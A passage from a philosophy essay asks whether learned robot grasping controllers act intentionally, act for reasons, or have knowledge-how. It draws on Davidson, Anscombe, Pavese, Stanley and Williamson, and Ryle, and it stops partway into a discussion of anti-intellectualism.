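For Davidson, the attitudes must be propositional. A that-clause gives the content of Larry's belief that he can get a haircut at Gus's, and one can treat his desire the same way, as a desire that he get one. It does not follow that Larry's brain stores a sentence about Gus. Davidson argued elsewhere that only creatures with language have beliefs, but one can accept his theory of action without accepting this.

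For Anscombe, the reason for an action is what the agent's answer to "Why?" expresses, rather than the sentence used to give it. Singh takes her to hold that reasons are the contents of an agent's mental states, not the states themselves.

Philosophers dispute whether practical knowledge is also propositional. Pavese (2022) argues in *Practical Knowledge First* that it is, and points out that Anscombe repeatedly reports it with that-clauses. Others deny this because they connect practical knowledge closely with practical reasoning, and a piece of reasoning is not a proposition. Kim Frost, for example, treats practical knowledge as a capacity to do something rational and to know particular actions.

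Both theories require states with the right content and the right role, though these states need not have a sentence-like format. It is not clear that the pushing robot has any such states.

### Applying the two theories to the robot

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) asks whether robots can act in light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. He grants that one can explain a robot's behaviour by studying its programming and surroundings, but he is asking about motivating reasons. The mug's position helps to explain the robot's push, but it is hard to say what would make it a consideration that the robot acted on.

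A value-based controller satisfies the causal part of Davidson's theory. If engineers lowered the stored value of pushing from 0.81 to 0.50, below that of a direct grasp, the robot would grasp the mug without pushing it first. This is better evidence about causes than anyone has in Larry's case. The causation could also be deviant. Suppose the calculation overheats a circuit, the arm twitches, and the twitch knocks the mug inward. The values favoured a push and caused one, but the robot was no more in control than the climber. In normal operation, however, a controller such as QT-Opt scores new candidate movements at every step using the latest camera image, so its next movement can change if the mug slides.

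The theory also requires a belief and a pro-attitude that rationalise the push, and this requirement is harder to satisfy. Larry's belief and desire can change separately. He might learn that Gus has closed and still want a haircut, or stop wanting a haircut and still believe that Gus could give him one. The score of 0.81 cannot be separated in this way, because it combines the chance of a successful grasp with the size of the reward and the discount for delay. No part of it is evidently a belief that the mug is near the edge. A high score favours pushing over the alternatives, so one could call it a pro-attitude towards pushing, but that would be at most half of a primary reason. A policy-only controller has no such score. A planning controller looks more promising, because its prediction of what a push will do is separate from its evaluation of the result, and engineers could alter either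 one alone.

The arm seems even further from meeting Anscombe's requirements. It doesn't answer "Why?", and it cannot reject the question as the man with the grass killer does. It also isn't obvious that any of its states represent what it is doing. QT-Opt represents each candidate movement before the arm makes it, which slightly resembles knowing without observation. But it represents the movement as a displacement or rotation of the gripper, with no evident representation of moving a mug to safety. This is almost the reverse of the human pattern Newstead describes, in which a person knows her purpose but not the details of her movement.

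Vision-language-action models are a less clear case. The subtask descriptions that π0.6 generates before it moves, such as "pick up the coffee cup", describe the movement broadly and place it within a larger task. An Anscombean might still deny that the model knows what the arm is doing, since it would have generated the same words even if the gripper had missed the cup.

That objection alone isn't decisive, because Anscombe discussed a similar human case. Suppose she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes closed, and the chalk leaves no mark. She suggested that her knowledge would be the same and that the mistake would lie in the performance. Frost replies that all knowledge has to agree with what is known, and he attributes the suggestion to an imagined opponent who is only partly right. On his reading, the person keeps the capacity when the chalk fails but does not know that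 she is writing those words. So the model's words could express knowledge only when the arm does what they describe and the model understands the movement in those terms.

### The carbon-copier and the batter

The robot's failure to meet these requirements counts against it only if people meet them whenever they act intentionally. Davidson thought they don't. In his example, someone presses hard on a page, intending to produce ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know that he is succeeding or believe it with any confidence. Davidson said that if he is producing ten copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally.

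Defenders of Anscombe reply that the man making ten copies would succeed by luck. Michael Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket, and Will Small compares him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Thompson adds that practical knowledge concerns actions in progress. Normally someone who needed ten copies would keep going until he had them, and would know throughout what he was doing.

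Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, therefore use an example that clearly involves skill. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols batted .359, when the major-league average was .263. If he swings intending to get a base hit and gets one, Shepherd and Carter think he got it intentionally, because years of practice explain his success. But he fails almost two times in three, so they deny that he normally knows, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. Similarly, someone who tries to crack an egg without spilling any on the counter may often fail, and still do it intentionally when she succeeds.

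The general argument is that knowledge requires more reliability than intentional action does. Many epistemologists hold that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, but an agent with enough control over what happens can act intentionally despite a high risk of failure. Shepherd and Carter argue that theories of knowledge without this condition give the same result. For instance, if knowledge has to come from a reliable ability to form true beliefs, the required success rate will be closer to 90% than to any baseball player's batting average.

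Small's response is more demanding. He thinks that an agent who is doing something intentionally knows that it will be no accident if she succeeds and some accident if she fails. This fits someone walking across a room, but not the batter. When Pujols gets out, it is usually no accident, because even excellent players get out in most attempts. Saving the requirement would mean denying that he ever gets a hit intentionally, and I see no independent reason to deny that.

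A robot whose grasps near the edge succeed 60% of the time is in a similar position to Pujols at bat. We therefore can't deny that it grasps intentionally merely because it doesn't know its grasp will succeed. But Pujols intends to get a hit, and the argument doesn't show that a robot intends anything.

### Pavese's defence of practical knowledge

One way to keep a knowledge requirement is to weaken it. The copier may not know that he is making ten copies, but he knows that he is writing. Kieran Setiya proposes that whenever someone acts intentionally, he does at least one thing while believing that he is doing it. Speaks accepts that this is true of intentional action, but notes that it no longer separates intentional actions from unintentional ones. The man who alerts a burglar by flipping a switch also knows that he is flipping the switch, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally.

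Pavese's requirement is more specific. To do something intentionally, a person must know that she is doing one thing in order to do another. The copier knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and Pujols knows that he is swinging in order to hit the ball. The man at the switch isn't flipping it in order to alert a burglar, so he can't know that he is. In her full theory, this knowledge must also come from knowing how to do what one is doing.

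Pavese uses a clown to show why the purpose has to be part of what the agent knows. A clown who tumbles for an audience does so intentionally. Suppose instead that he trips over his long trousers on the way to the stage. His training helps him recognise at once that he is tumbling, so he knows through his skill what is happening. But he is not making any movement in order to tumble, and the fall is an accident.

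On Pavese's view, a person who acts intentionally need not know that she is acting intentionally. Pavese imagines a basketball player, Mary, with a device in her head that will take over her movements if she is about to miss. Mary couldn't tell if this happened. If the device stays off, she shoots intentionally but doesn't know that she is shooting intentionally. A dog looking for a buried bone can likewise know that it is searching without having the concept of intentional action. Pavese also offers a weaker version of her view for cases like the driver who gets home on autopilot. He only has to be in a position to know what he is doing, meaning that if he believed he was doing it, he would know it.

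A person can do something intentionally without being able to explain how she does it. Chicken sexers, for example, can sort chicks by sex without being able to say how. Drawing on her account of knowledge-how, Pavese thinks that such people represent what they are doing in a practical way that they may be unable to put into words.

In her reply to the baseball example, she accepts Shepherd and Carter's main point, that Pujols might not know that he is getting a hit. They leave open whether an agent must know what he is doing under some description, though they regard falling back on this requirement as a significant concession. The remaining dispute is over whether knowledge of means and ends accompanies every intentional action, including very fast or habitual ones.

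Speaks suspects that we know what we are doing because we are doing it intentionally, and not the other way round. A similar worry applies to Pavese's proposal that the intention in Pujols's action consists in his knowledge that he is swinging in order to hit the ball. Pujols can know this only if it is true, and one might think that something other than the knowledge has to make it true. Anyone who finds the proposal implausible can still accept that the knowledge normally accompanies intentional action.

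In earlier work, Pavese suggested that knowledge of probabilities might be enough. An archer could know that shooting in a certain way is likely to hit the target, even if a gust of wind could spoil the shot. Shepherd and Carter respond with Ticha, a pessimistic basketball player who thinks a shot has a 25% chance of going in when the chance is really 50%. If she scores, she seems to score intentionally, despite her false belief about the odds. A controller's stored values can be too low in the same way and still rank the movements correctly. If Shepherd and Carter are right about Ticha, inaccurate values would not by themselves prevent a robot from acting intentionally.

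The value-based robot has another problem meeting Pavese's main requirement. Its training made pushing valuable because a push leads to an easier grasp, but the stored number does not represent what the push is for. A planning controller might predict that a push will move the mug to where a grasp will succeed, which is closer to the rudimentary conception of means and ends that Pavese attributes to animals and children. It would also have to represent that it is now pushing for that purpose. The weaker version of the requirement doesn't obviously help. We understand well enough how the distracted driver could form a belief about what he is doing, but if a controller cannot have beliefs, asking what it would know if it had one tells us little about it.

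### Habits and idle actions

Robots without a planner don't deliberate before they move, but people often don't either. Kalis and Ometto describe someone who goes running every morning at nine. When the clock shows nine, she reaches for her running shoes without thinking, and might do so even the day after injuring her knee. Psychologists usually define habits as learned responses that environmental cues trigger directly and that don't adjust to short-term changes in goals. A controller with stored values is similar because it has to relearn when the value of an outcome changes.

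Kalis and Ometto argue that many habitual actions are nevertheless done for reasons. A follower of Davidson could say that unconscious beliefs and desires cause these actions. Kalis and Ometto reply that this makes deviant causal chains harder to rule out, because the usual remedies require the agent to reason about what to do or to treat her reasons as reasons. Their reply seems hasty, because Frankfurt's remedy requires only that something guide the movement, and guidance may not need conscious thought.

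On Kalis and Ometto's own explanation, which is Anscombean, the runner knows that she is reaching for her shoes in order to go running, even if she isn't attending to this and didn't think about it beforehand. One objection is that people often invent explanations for skilled behaviour. Players who catch a falling object, for example, may say that it falls at a constant speed when it is accelerating. Kalis and Ometto answer that this is a mistake about physics, and that the player still knows she is moving to a certain spot in order to catch the object. They go further and hold that people cannot be mistaken about how the means and ends of their own actions fit together. This follows from their definition of action, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that people do make such mistakes.

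If habitual actions can be done for reasons, a robot's lack of deliberation does not show that it acts without reasons. But on the Anscombean account, the runner's reaching for her shoes differs from a reflex because she knows her purpose in reaching for them, and the robot seems to lack this knowledge.

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, challenges the link between intentional action and "Why?" more directly. Suppose someone idly raises her hand and, when asked why, says "No reason." Anscombe thought the question still applied, just as the question of how much money is in someone's pocket still applies when the answer is "None."

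O'Brien thinks the comparison fails. The question about money doesn't presuppose that there is any, but "Why are you raising your hand?", understood as a request for the agent's reason, presupposes that she has one. "No reason" corrects this presupposition, just as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects the one in "Why did you steal the tarts?" If a question applies only when it has a true direct answer, "Why?" does not apply to the raised hand, even though the agent raised it intentionally. Anscombe may well have rejected that condition, since she also allowed answers that don't give reasons.

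O'Brien considers the reply that "Why?" applies whenever it draws out the agent's practical knowledge. The person who says "No reason" still knows that she is raising her hand and that she has no further purpose. But then, O'Brien argues, practical knowledge explains what is special about intentional action, and the question adds nothing. Another reply restricts the claim to paradigmatic intentional actions. O'Brien suggests that acting for reasons seems paradigmatic because adults rarely act unless something recommends the action to them. We also ask adults for reasons for their beliefs and preferences, so our asking "Why?" may have more to do with the kind of agent they are than with intentional action.

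If O'Brien is right, showing that the robot had no reason to push would not show that the push was unintentional. But O'Brien's view does not give the robot a reason. The person who idly raises her hand also has much that the robot may lack, including knowledge of what she is doing and a plan that the movement matches.

### Ability-constituting knowledge

Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, proposes that anyone who acts intentionally manifests "ability-constituting knowledge" of action, a requirement that followers of both Davidson and Anscombe could accept. Reasoning gives an easier example, which Kearl introduces with a story by Lewis Carroll. Someone knows that P, and that if P then Q, but fails to see that Q. Achilles suggests giving her the further premise that if both of these are true, then Q is true. But she could fail to see what follows from that too, however many premises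 were added. Kearl concludes that a competent reasoner's knowledge of the connection guides her from premises to conclusion without serving as another premise.

He thinks that action needs a similar link between reasons and movements. In one example, Al, who has never played darts, hits the bullseye with his first throw by luck, so he does not hit it intentionally. In another, Billy, a competent cyclist, says that to turn right, you start by steering right. Cyclists in fact typically start by steering left, and so does Billy, yet he turns right intentionally. Because what Billy says is false, the knowledge that guides him cannot be the knowledge he would use to explain the turn. Kearl adds that a person may not even be able to access such guiding knowledge.

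A follower of Davidson can use this to exclude deviant chains. Reasons cause a movement in the right way when the movement manifests the knowledge that constitutes the agent's ability, which the climber's loss of grip does not. A follower of Anscombe can still hold that intentional action involves knowledge, but has to give up the idea that the agent can always state it. Kearl sets aside cases like the batter, where the success rate is low, so he does not settle Pavese's dispute with Shepherd and Carter.

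A learned controller is more likely to meet Kearl's requirement than any of the other weakened ones. When QT-Opt knocked over a ketchup bottle before picking it up, its network linked what the camera showed to a useful movement, though nothing in the system could have explained the technique. Its high success rate on unfamiliar objects also makes it more like Billy than Al. A policy-only controller could qualify too, since Kearl's requirement does not include comparing values.

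These controllers meet it only if their trained abilities amount to knowledge. A sceptic could say that if knowledge need not be statable or accessible, "ability-constituting knowledge" is just another name for a reliable ability. Kearl's account also assumes that the agent has reasons, which this knowledge links to the movement. Billy wants to turn right, and his knowledge connects this desire to the way he steers. If the robot has nothing comparable, its push could be as skilful as Billy's turn, but it would not have pushed for a reason, and the answer to Sandis's question would still be no.

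## The view that knowledge-how is knowledge of facts

Kearl's account leaves open whether a trained ability can be knowledge. Intellectualists hold that all knowledge-how is knowledge of facts. Whether this rules out knowledge-how in a robot whose controller contains only numbers depends on what it takes to know a fact, and intellectualists often require less than their opponents expect. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, thinks the view seems surprising only because people picture factual knowledge as contemplative, when it can be "a state implicated directly in action". Ryle's argument that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress relies, in its simplest form, on this contemplative picture.

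### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave intellectualism its best-known modern form in a 2001 paper. On their analysis, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way w of riding, she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of w under a "practical mode of presentation". The main argument for the analysis concerns only the first condition, so the second needs a separate explanation.

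That argument starts from grammar. "Hannah knows where her bicycle is", "Hannah knows when to brake" and "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" all seem to combine the verb "know" with a question. On the standard account in linguistics, Hannah knows where her bicycle is if she knows a proposition that answers the question, for example that it is in the shed. Stanley and Williamson apply the same account to "how", so Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows a proposition that answers the question "How could I ride a bicycle?"

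The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this question has to be about what Hannah herself could do, because she might know how people in general ride without knowing how to do it. Knowing one answer is enough, just as someone with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta even though there are many others.

Some critics reply that English is a poor guide. The French sentence "Marie sait nager" literally means "Marie knows to swim" and contains no question word. Stanley responds that the sentence has an unspoken "how", but this doesn't work for Russian, which has a verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never combines with a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can also say without contradiction that John knows (in the ordinary sense) how to play the piano but does not *umetj* play it. Pavese answers in *Skill in Epistemology II* that the first half of this sentence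 can mean that John knows how one plays the piano, and the second that he doesn't know how to play it himself. If so, the sentence does not show that there are two kinds of knowing how to play it oneself.

John Bengson and Marc Moffett object that knowing how to do something is knowing a way of doing it, much as one might know Rome, rather than knowing a proposition about it. Pavese points out that people also *learn* how to do things, and that "I learned the capital of Italy" cannot mean that I became acquainted with Rome. She nevertheless regards the linguistic dispute as unsettled and thinks the best case for intellectualism lies elsewhere. We might learn from the linguistic argument what we are claiming when we say that a robot knows how to grasp a mug, but not whether the claim is true.

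Pavese's preferred argument starts from intentional action. Both camps agree that knowing how to do something involves being able to do it intentionally. Many philosophers think that acting intentionally requires a plan, and that a plan includes a belief about how to achieve the result. Knowledge-how would then require such a belief too. An example from David Carr shows why ability alone isn't enough for knowledge-how. Someone might be able to make arm movements that happen to spell out a poem in semaphore. If she can't identify the movements as a performance of the poem, she doesn't know how to perform it in semaphore.

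### Why the knowledge has to be practical

Suppose Hannah reads in a book that a cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction of a fall, and that anyone as fit as Hannah can ride this way. The book is right and she believes it, but when she gets on a bicycle, she falls off. She knows that this is a way for her to ride a bicycle, yet she doesn't know how to ride one.

Stanley has suggested that the problem is the word "could". Hannah learns from the book how she could ride after training, but she needs to know how she could ride in her present physical condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Ephraim Glick with an example that challenges this reply. A skilled swimmer loses her memory and forgets how to swim, although her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself from the previous day and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown if someone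 threw her into a pool. The example makes it hard for intellectualists to do without the practical mode of presentation.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. In an example from John Perry, a shopper leaves a trail of sugar through a supermarket. He knows that the person making the mess has a leaking bag, but he doesn't realise that he is that person. Once he realises this, he is still thinking about the same person, but now he is disposed to check his own cart. Stanley and Williamson think something similar separates Hannah from Alice, who can ride. Both know that a certain way of riding is open to them, but only Alice thinks of it practically, which involves complex dispositions to act.

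Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, finds no reason to take the proposal seriously. He argues that Hannah's case leads to a special mode of presentation only if one already assumes that knowing how to ride is knowing a proposition of the kind she learned from the book. Without that assumption, her fall is a counterexample. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, defends Stanley and Williamson on this point, since their linguistic argument was meant to support the assumption independently. But he rejects the practical mode for other reasons. It is natural to say that the shopper would have stopped if only he had thought of the culprit as himself, but much less natural to say that Hannah could ride if only she thought about the cyclist's technique a little differently.

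Some critics object that "practical mode of presentation" just renames knowledge-how. John Koethe argues that Hannah thinks of a way of riding practically only if she knows how to carry it out, so the analysis would explain knowing how to ride in terms of more knowledge-how. Intellectualists might reply that knowledge-how can be a kind of knowledge-that even if nobody can define it without circularity, just as assassination is a kind of killing. Glick answers that a circular formula doesn't show that one thing is a kind of another. Someone regrets something if and only if she believes it happened and regrets it, but this doesn't make regret a kind of belief.

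The other form of the charge is that the practical mode is a consequence of ability. Someone hammering a nail can think "this is how to use a hammer" in a way that an onlooker perhaps can't. But she may be able to think this only because she already knows how to use a hammer. Intellectualists need the thought to explain the know-how, and Glick finds no argument for this in the literature. They also can't identify the practical thought with a feeling of one's own limbs moving, because people know how to do calculations, which involves no such feeling, and some people have learned to move without any feedback from their limbs.

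### Pavese's comparison with programs

Pavese clarifies the practical mode by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a given system can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On her account, people who represent a task practically represent its parts, and how to combine them, through instructions they can execute. They can perform the whole task because they can perform each part.

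This explains what went wrong with Hannah's book. "Steer towards the side you are falling to" is a correct instruction, but a beginner can't follow it in the fraction of a second available. Alice can represent the same technique as small adjustments she can make. So the same instructions may be practical for one person and not for another, depending on what each can already do.

Critics such as Neil Levy object that the representations controlling skilled movement are not conceptual, so they cannot form part of a thought about a way of doing something. Pavese replies that practical representations need not be conceptual. The brain's motor representations also break a task down into the most basic operations of the system that uses them, which is what makes a representation practical.

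If Pavese is right, the practical mode is more than a name for ability, because it explains how a complex ability depends on simpler ones. But knowledge-how then entails ability, which Stanley and Williamson denied. Pavese accepts this, provided that "ability" means that one would succeed if one tried in suitable circumstances. An anti-intellectualist could accept her whole description of the cyclist as an account of what a trained ability consists in. The two sides would then still disagree about whether the cyclist also knows a proposition that includes this representation.

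### What a grasping robot might know

If the robot arm knows how to pick up a mug, the analysis requires it to know something like the fact that moving the gripper over the rim and closing it there is a way for the arm to pick up the mug. A trained network plausibly has part of this knowledge. Given an image, QT-Opt's network selects one of the movements the gripper could make, and the arm makes it. Unlike Hannah, who after reading the book could describe a way of riding but not execute it, the robot executes a way of grasping that it cannot describe.

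Pavese's comparison fits some controllers better than others. The arms in QT-Opt at first followed a hand-written program, which was the most literal program in the system's history and usually failed. The learned controller that replaced it chooses one movement at a time and never sets out a whole grasp in steps. π0.6 is closer to Pavese's model because it generates a sequence of commands that the motors can carry out. But the hand-written program shows that executable instructions are not sufficient for knowledge-how, because they may describe a poor way of doing the task.

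Knowledge of a fact also requires something that can be true, and an instruction such as "Close the gripper" is neither true nor false. The claim that closing the gripper now is a way to pick up the mug can be true, so something in the robot would have to present the movement as a way of succeeding. In a value-based controller, the score is an obvious candidate, because training adjusts it to match how well things go after the movement. A policy-only controller has no such score, so if it takes the movement to be a way of succeeding, that can only be its disposition to make the movement.

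QT-Opt seems to know, at most, how to pick things up. It earned the same reward whatever it lifted, so nothing in its training required it to distinguish picking up a mug from picking up a bottle. When it lifts a mug, it may succeed without knowing how to pick up mugs in particular, like the person whose arm movements happen to spell out a poem. The case for knowing how to pick up cups is stronger for a vision-language-action model that picks out the coffee cup from other objects when instructed.

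The words "for oneself" in the analysis raise another difficulty, since a controller may have no representation of itself. Stanley explains first-person thought partly through dispositions. If I think of a cold body as mine, for example, I will put a coat on it. A controller that receives the height of one gripper and uses it to move that gripper has a very rudimentary disposition of this kind. It may need nothing more as long as it never has to tell its own gripper from another. If a second arm reached into the bin and the controller tried to correct for that arm's movements, the lack of any further self-representation would matter.

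Knowledge also requires more than true belief, and philosophers have traditionally added justification. Yuri Cath imagines Charlie, who learns to change a light bulb from accurate instructions in a manual whose author has filled the rest with mistakes. Cath thinks that Charlie knows how to change the bulb even though his belief is true by luck. If so, knowledge-how has weaker requirements than ordinary factual knowledge. Others disagree, and an experiment on people's intuitions about such cases had mixed results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

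The case for the robot's knowledge may not depend on Cath's argument. QT-Opt learned its way of grasping through long trial and error, and training would have changed that method if it had kept failing. If justification requires only a reliable source, this training looks like a better source than a bad manual with one page that happens to be correct. The case would be different if engineers had set the network's parameters at random and it had happened to grasp well. If justification instead requires grounds that one can cite, the robot has none, but neither do chicken sexers.

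### How little belief may require

The most serious obstacle is belief, which knowledge of facts is usually thought to require. Human skill raises a problem for intellectualists here too. Ball players about to make a catch repeatedly shift their gaze ahead of the ball. These eye movements are part of how they catch, yet they believe that they watch the ball the whole time. If believing something means being prepared to acknowledge it, these players know how to catch without believing that their actual way of catching is a way to catch.

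Intellectualists can reply with Robert Stalnaker's less demanding conception of belief. On this view, to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if p and one's other beliefs were true. A player who intentionally catches the ball in a certain way, game after game, is disposed to act in a way that satisfies her desire to catch it if that way works. So she believes that it works, even if she would deny it when asked, and she can believe this while also holding her false belief about where she is looking.

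Stalnaker's definition of belief refers to the agent's desires "whatever they are", so a belief should guide action differently when the agent's desires change. A person who believes that pressing a button opens a door will press it when she wants to go out and leave it alone when she wants to keep the door shut. A value-based controller trained only to pick up mugs is disposed to move in a way that succeeds if closing the gripper this way picks up mugs. That disposition doesn't show that it believes this, because it can't use the information for a different goal. If the goal became leaving the mug on the table, it would have to learn again, whereas a planning controller could use the same prediction for either goal. A vision-language-action model can at least do different things with the same mug when it receives different instructions.

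Requiring that a belief be usable for more than one goal prevents belief from being attributed too easily, without requiring language or reflection. A defender of the simpler robot might object that it has only one desire, so its behaviour never needs to vary. But by that reasoning, a smoke detector would believe that sounding is a way to give a warning, as long as someone credited it with a single desire to warn. The requirement also excludes some robots that are very good at grasping, and it leaves open whether an instruction or a reward gives a robot anything like a desire.

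Knowledge-how need not involve high confidence. Kieran Setiya describes a man recovering from paralysis who doesn't believe that he can clench his fist, tries, and clenches it intentionally. Pavese replies that the man must have given success some chance, which could be the kind of probabilistic knowledge she attributed to the archer. If Pavese is right, a controller's low score for a difficult grasp would not rule out knowledge-how, but one would still have to show that the score is a degree of confidence.

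Intellectualism therefore doesn't imply that robots lack knowledge-how. If belief requires acknowledging a proposition, the arm doesn't know how to grasp, but the ball players don't know how to catch either. If belief requires only the right dispositions, several kinds of controller may qualify even though they contain no sentences.

### The amnesic patient and the rat

One objection to intellectualism comes from the study of memory. Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which stores facts and events that people can bring to mind, from procedural memory, which underlies motor skills. To treat the epilepsy of a patient known as HM, surgeons removed most of the brain tissue he needed to form new declarative memories. He still improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Critics of intellectualism conclude that skills and knowledge of facts belong to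 different systems. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, Stephens and Felix (2020) argue that intellectualism is neuropsychologically implausible. They quote Michael Devitt's description of procedural knowledge as "embodied, probably unrepresented rules that are inaccessible to consciousness".

Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer, and separately Pavese, point out that HM could not do the task unless someone told him what it was at the start of each trial. His skill therefore depended partly on declarative knowledge. This is a good reply to the claim that procedural memory produced the whole performance. It is a less convincing defence of the view that his growing skill was itself knowledge of facts, because he received a reminder of the task every time while his tracing improved. Similarly, an instruction specifies what π0.6 should do on each occasion, and the model's trained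 parameters determine how well it does it.

Pavese has a better reply, that propositional knowledge doesn't have to be declarative. The procedural system may contain the practical representations that her theory needs, even if nobody can put them into words. The main disagreement is then over Devitt's suggestion that procedural rules are probably unrepresented. An effect of training on behaviour does not show that anything in a brain or a network represents a way of acting.

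The philosopher Robert Audi raises a related problem with a rat that learns to press a bar. The rat seems to know how to press it without knowing any relevant proposition. Stanley and Williamson note that people readily credit animals with factual knowledge, as when they say that a dog knows its owner is arriving, but an opponent could regard such talk as loose. Another reply is that the rat's behaviour might resemble human skill without having the same explanation. Stanley and Krakauer say they are agnostic about whether animals have skills at all, which protects their theory but leaves Audi's question open.

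Experiments with rats allow a more definite answer. Stephens and Felix quote a review of research in which rats extensively trained to press a lever for food kept pressing it even when they no longer valued the food. The researchers distinguish this habitual pressing from goal-directed pressing, which depends on an association between the action and its outcome. On the undemanding conception of belief, a rat that presses in the goal-directed way plausibly believes that pressing brings food. There is much less reason to attribute this belief to the overtrained rat, although it still knows how to press the lever.

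An intellectualist can answer that these are different propositions. To know how to press a lever, the rat has to know that pushing down with its paws in a certain way is a way to press it. It doesn't have to know that pressing brings food, or want the food. This answer makes the analysis consistent with the case of the overtrained rat, but it requires evidence that the rat treats the movement as a way of pressing the lever, and does not merely make the movement when it sees the lever. One could test for this by blocking the usual movement and seeing whether the rat finds another way to push the lever down. The same test would work on a robot whose usual approach to the mug is obstructed, although one would also expect success from a flexible ability that involves no knowledge of facts.

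## The view that knowledge-how is a trained capacity

Ryle thought that a flexible ability of this kind could be knowledge without depending on any knowledge of facts. His view seems to suit robots, because training clearly gives them abilities, while it is much less clear that it gives them beliefs. But Ryle expected a skilled agent to keep learning as well as to succeed reliably, and many robots stop learning before they are deployed.

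### Ryle's regress

Ryle's best-known argument is that intellectualism would make action impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs its simplest version from premises like these:

1. Whoever does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something is knowing some proposition (intellectualism).
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, one has to contemplate the proposition.
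4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something one does.

Suppose the waiter slides a mug inward, using his knowledge of how to do so. According to intellectualism, this is knowledge of a proposition, so he has to contemplate that proposition to use it. Contemplating is also something he does, so he must use his knowledge of how to contemplate, which requires contemplating another proposition, and so on without end. He would therefore never move the mug. Since waiters do move mugs, at least one premise is false, and Ryle concluded that intellectualism was false.

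Intellectualists reject the other premises. Carl Ginet pointed out that someone leaving a room may turn the knob and push the door automatically. She uses her knowledge that this will open the door without formulating the proposition to herself. The first premise is also too strong, since a person who trips by accident doesn't use any knowledge of how to trip. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops even for someone who contemplates a proposition, because he may not do so intentionally. A driver who brakes at a red light doesn't set out to consider that the light is red. Noë suggests that such contemplation could be intentional but unconscious, though it is hard to see why it always would be.

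Ryle anticipated the reply that people know the relevant rules only implicitly. *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* (Kremer, 2017) describes his objection that implicit knowledge doesn't explain why someone who explicitly accepts the right rules can still perform badly. Hannah, who read how to ride a bicycle and then fell off, is an example. This objection doesn't depend on a regress, and it is the one that practical modes of presentation are meant to answer.

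Later versions of the regress argument do not rely on contemplation. One assumes that using any piece of factual knowledge requires knowing how to use it. Stanley replies that the same should then be true of knowledge-how, so Ryle would face a regress too. Another version starts from the fact that people can use their knowledge intelligently without doing so intentionally. A driver who remembers to check her blind spot while reversing uses the right fact at the right moment. If she needs further factual knowledge to guide this, she must use that knowledge intelligently too.

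Intellectualists can answer that the driver's remembering her blind spot is merely evidence of her know-how and isn't guided by it. But something still made her think of the blind spot at that moment. If it was a trained disposition that works without her consulting any facts, an anti-intellectualist will say that such dispositions are a large part of what makes someone a good driver.

An old-fashioned robot program shows where a regress of this kind can stop. If the program contains a rule for pushing mugs that are near an edge, the processor executes that rule without needing another one for how to apply it. Ryle's argument makes a good case that knowledge must at some point produce behaviour directly, and some scholars think he wanted to show only this. The argument doesn't show that knowledge of facts can't produce behaviour directly.

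Stanley also complains that Ryle attacked a position nobody held. Kremer replies that philosophers such as G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing had defended a very similar position in print. Julia Tanney thinks the recent debate has misunderstood Ryle more deeply. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she argues that if an inner state is supposed to make behaviour intelligent, one can always ask what makes the agent apply that state correctly. Calling this step automatic does not explain why it succeeds.

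Tanney's puppy, Rasteau, has learned to sit on command. She thinks "he knows how to sit when told" and "he knows that he should sit when told" are two ways of reporting the same training, and neither implies that the dog grasps a proposition. If she is right, it may be a mistake to ask which of two kinds of knowledge a robot has. But her complaint about unexplained success is less persuasive for robots, because engineers can inspect a controller's internal states and alter them to see what effect they have.

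### Habits and skills

Ryle thought that an intelligent agent applies standards as well as meeting them. She notices and corrects her mistakes, tries to improve on her successes, and learns from other people's examples. A clock that keeps good time and a circus seal that performs its tricks perfectly meet standards without applying them, so Ryle would not call either of them intelligent. He distinguished skill from habit in the same way, since earlier performances of a skill modify later ones instead of just being repeated, as they are in a habit.

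Habits come from drill, or imposed repetition. Training includes a lot of drill, but it also develops the pupil's judgement through criticism and example. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, discuss Ryle's example of a child who can recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end. Ryle thinks she has only begun to learn them. She has learned them properly once she can answer questions in any order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people.

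None of this requires the agent to stop and reflect. Ryle said that a tennis player is thinking about the game just by playing it attentively and applying what she has learned to new situations. He also thought that people use the same knowledge in doing something and in judging how others do it. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can spot a pupil's mistake and predict its result. QT-Opt has at most a rudimentary version of this ability. Its value network could score a movement that another arm of the same type had made, but it couldn't explain what was wrong with a bad one.

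Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, objects that Ryle's contrast between skill and habit confuses two senses of "automatically". We say that a person acted automatically to explain how she succeeded without paying attention, as when an experienced driver changes gear. We also say it to explain a mistake, as when someone sets off for work on her day off. If Hertzberg is right, a robot's lack of attention doesn't make its movements rigid habits. To tell whether they are rigid, one has to see what the robot does when circumstances change.

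### Why ability may not be enough

Anti-intellectualists need to explain why a trained capacity counts as knowledge when a mere knack does not. *A Solution to the General Epistemic Problem for Anti-Intellectualism* (Khalaj, 2023) starts from Hawley's suggestion that knowledge of facts and knowledge-how both combine success with the absence of luck. For knowledge of facts, success is having a true belief, and for knowledge-how, it is that one would succeed if one tried.

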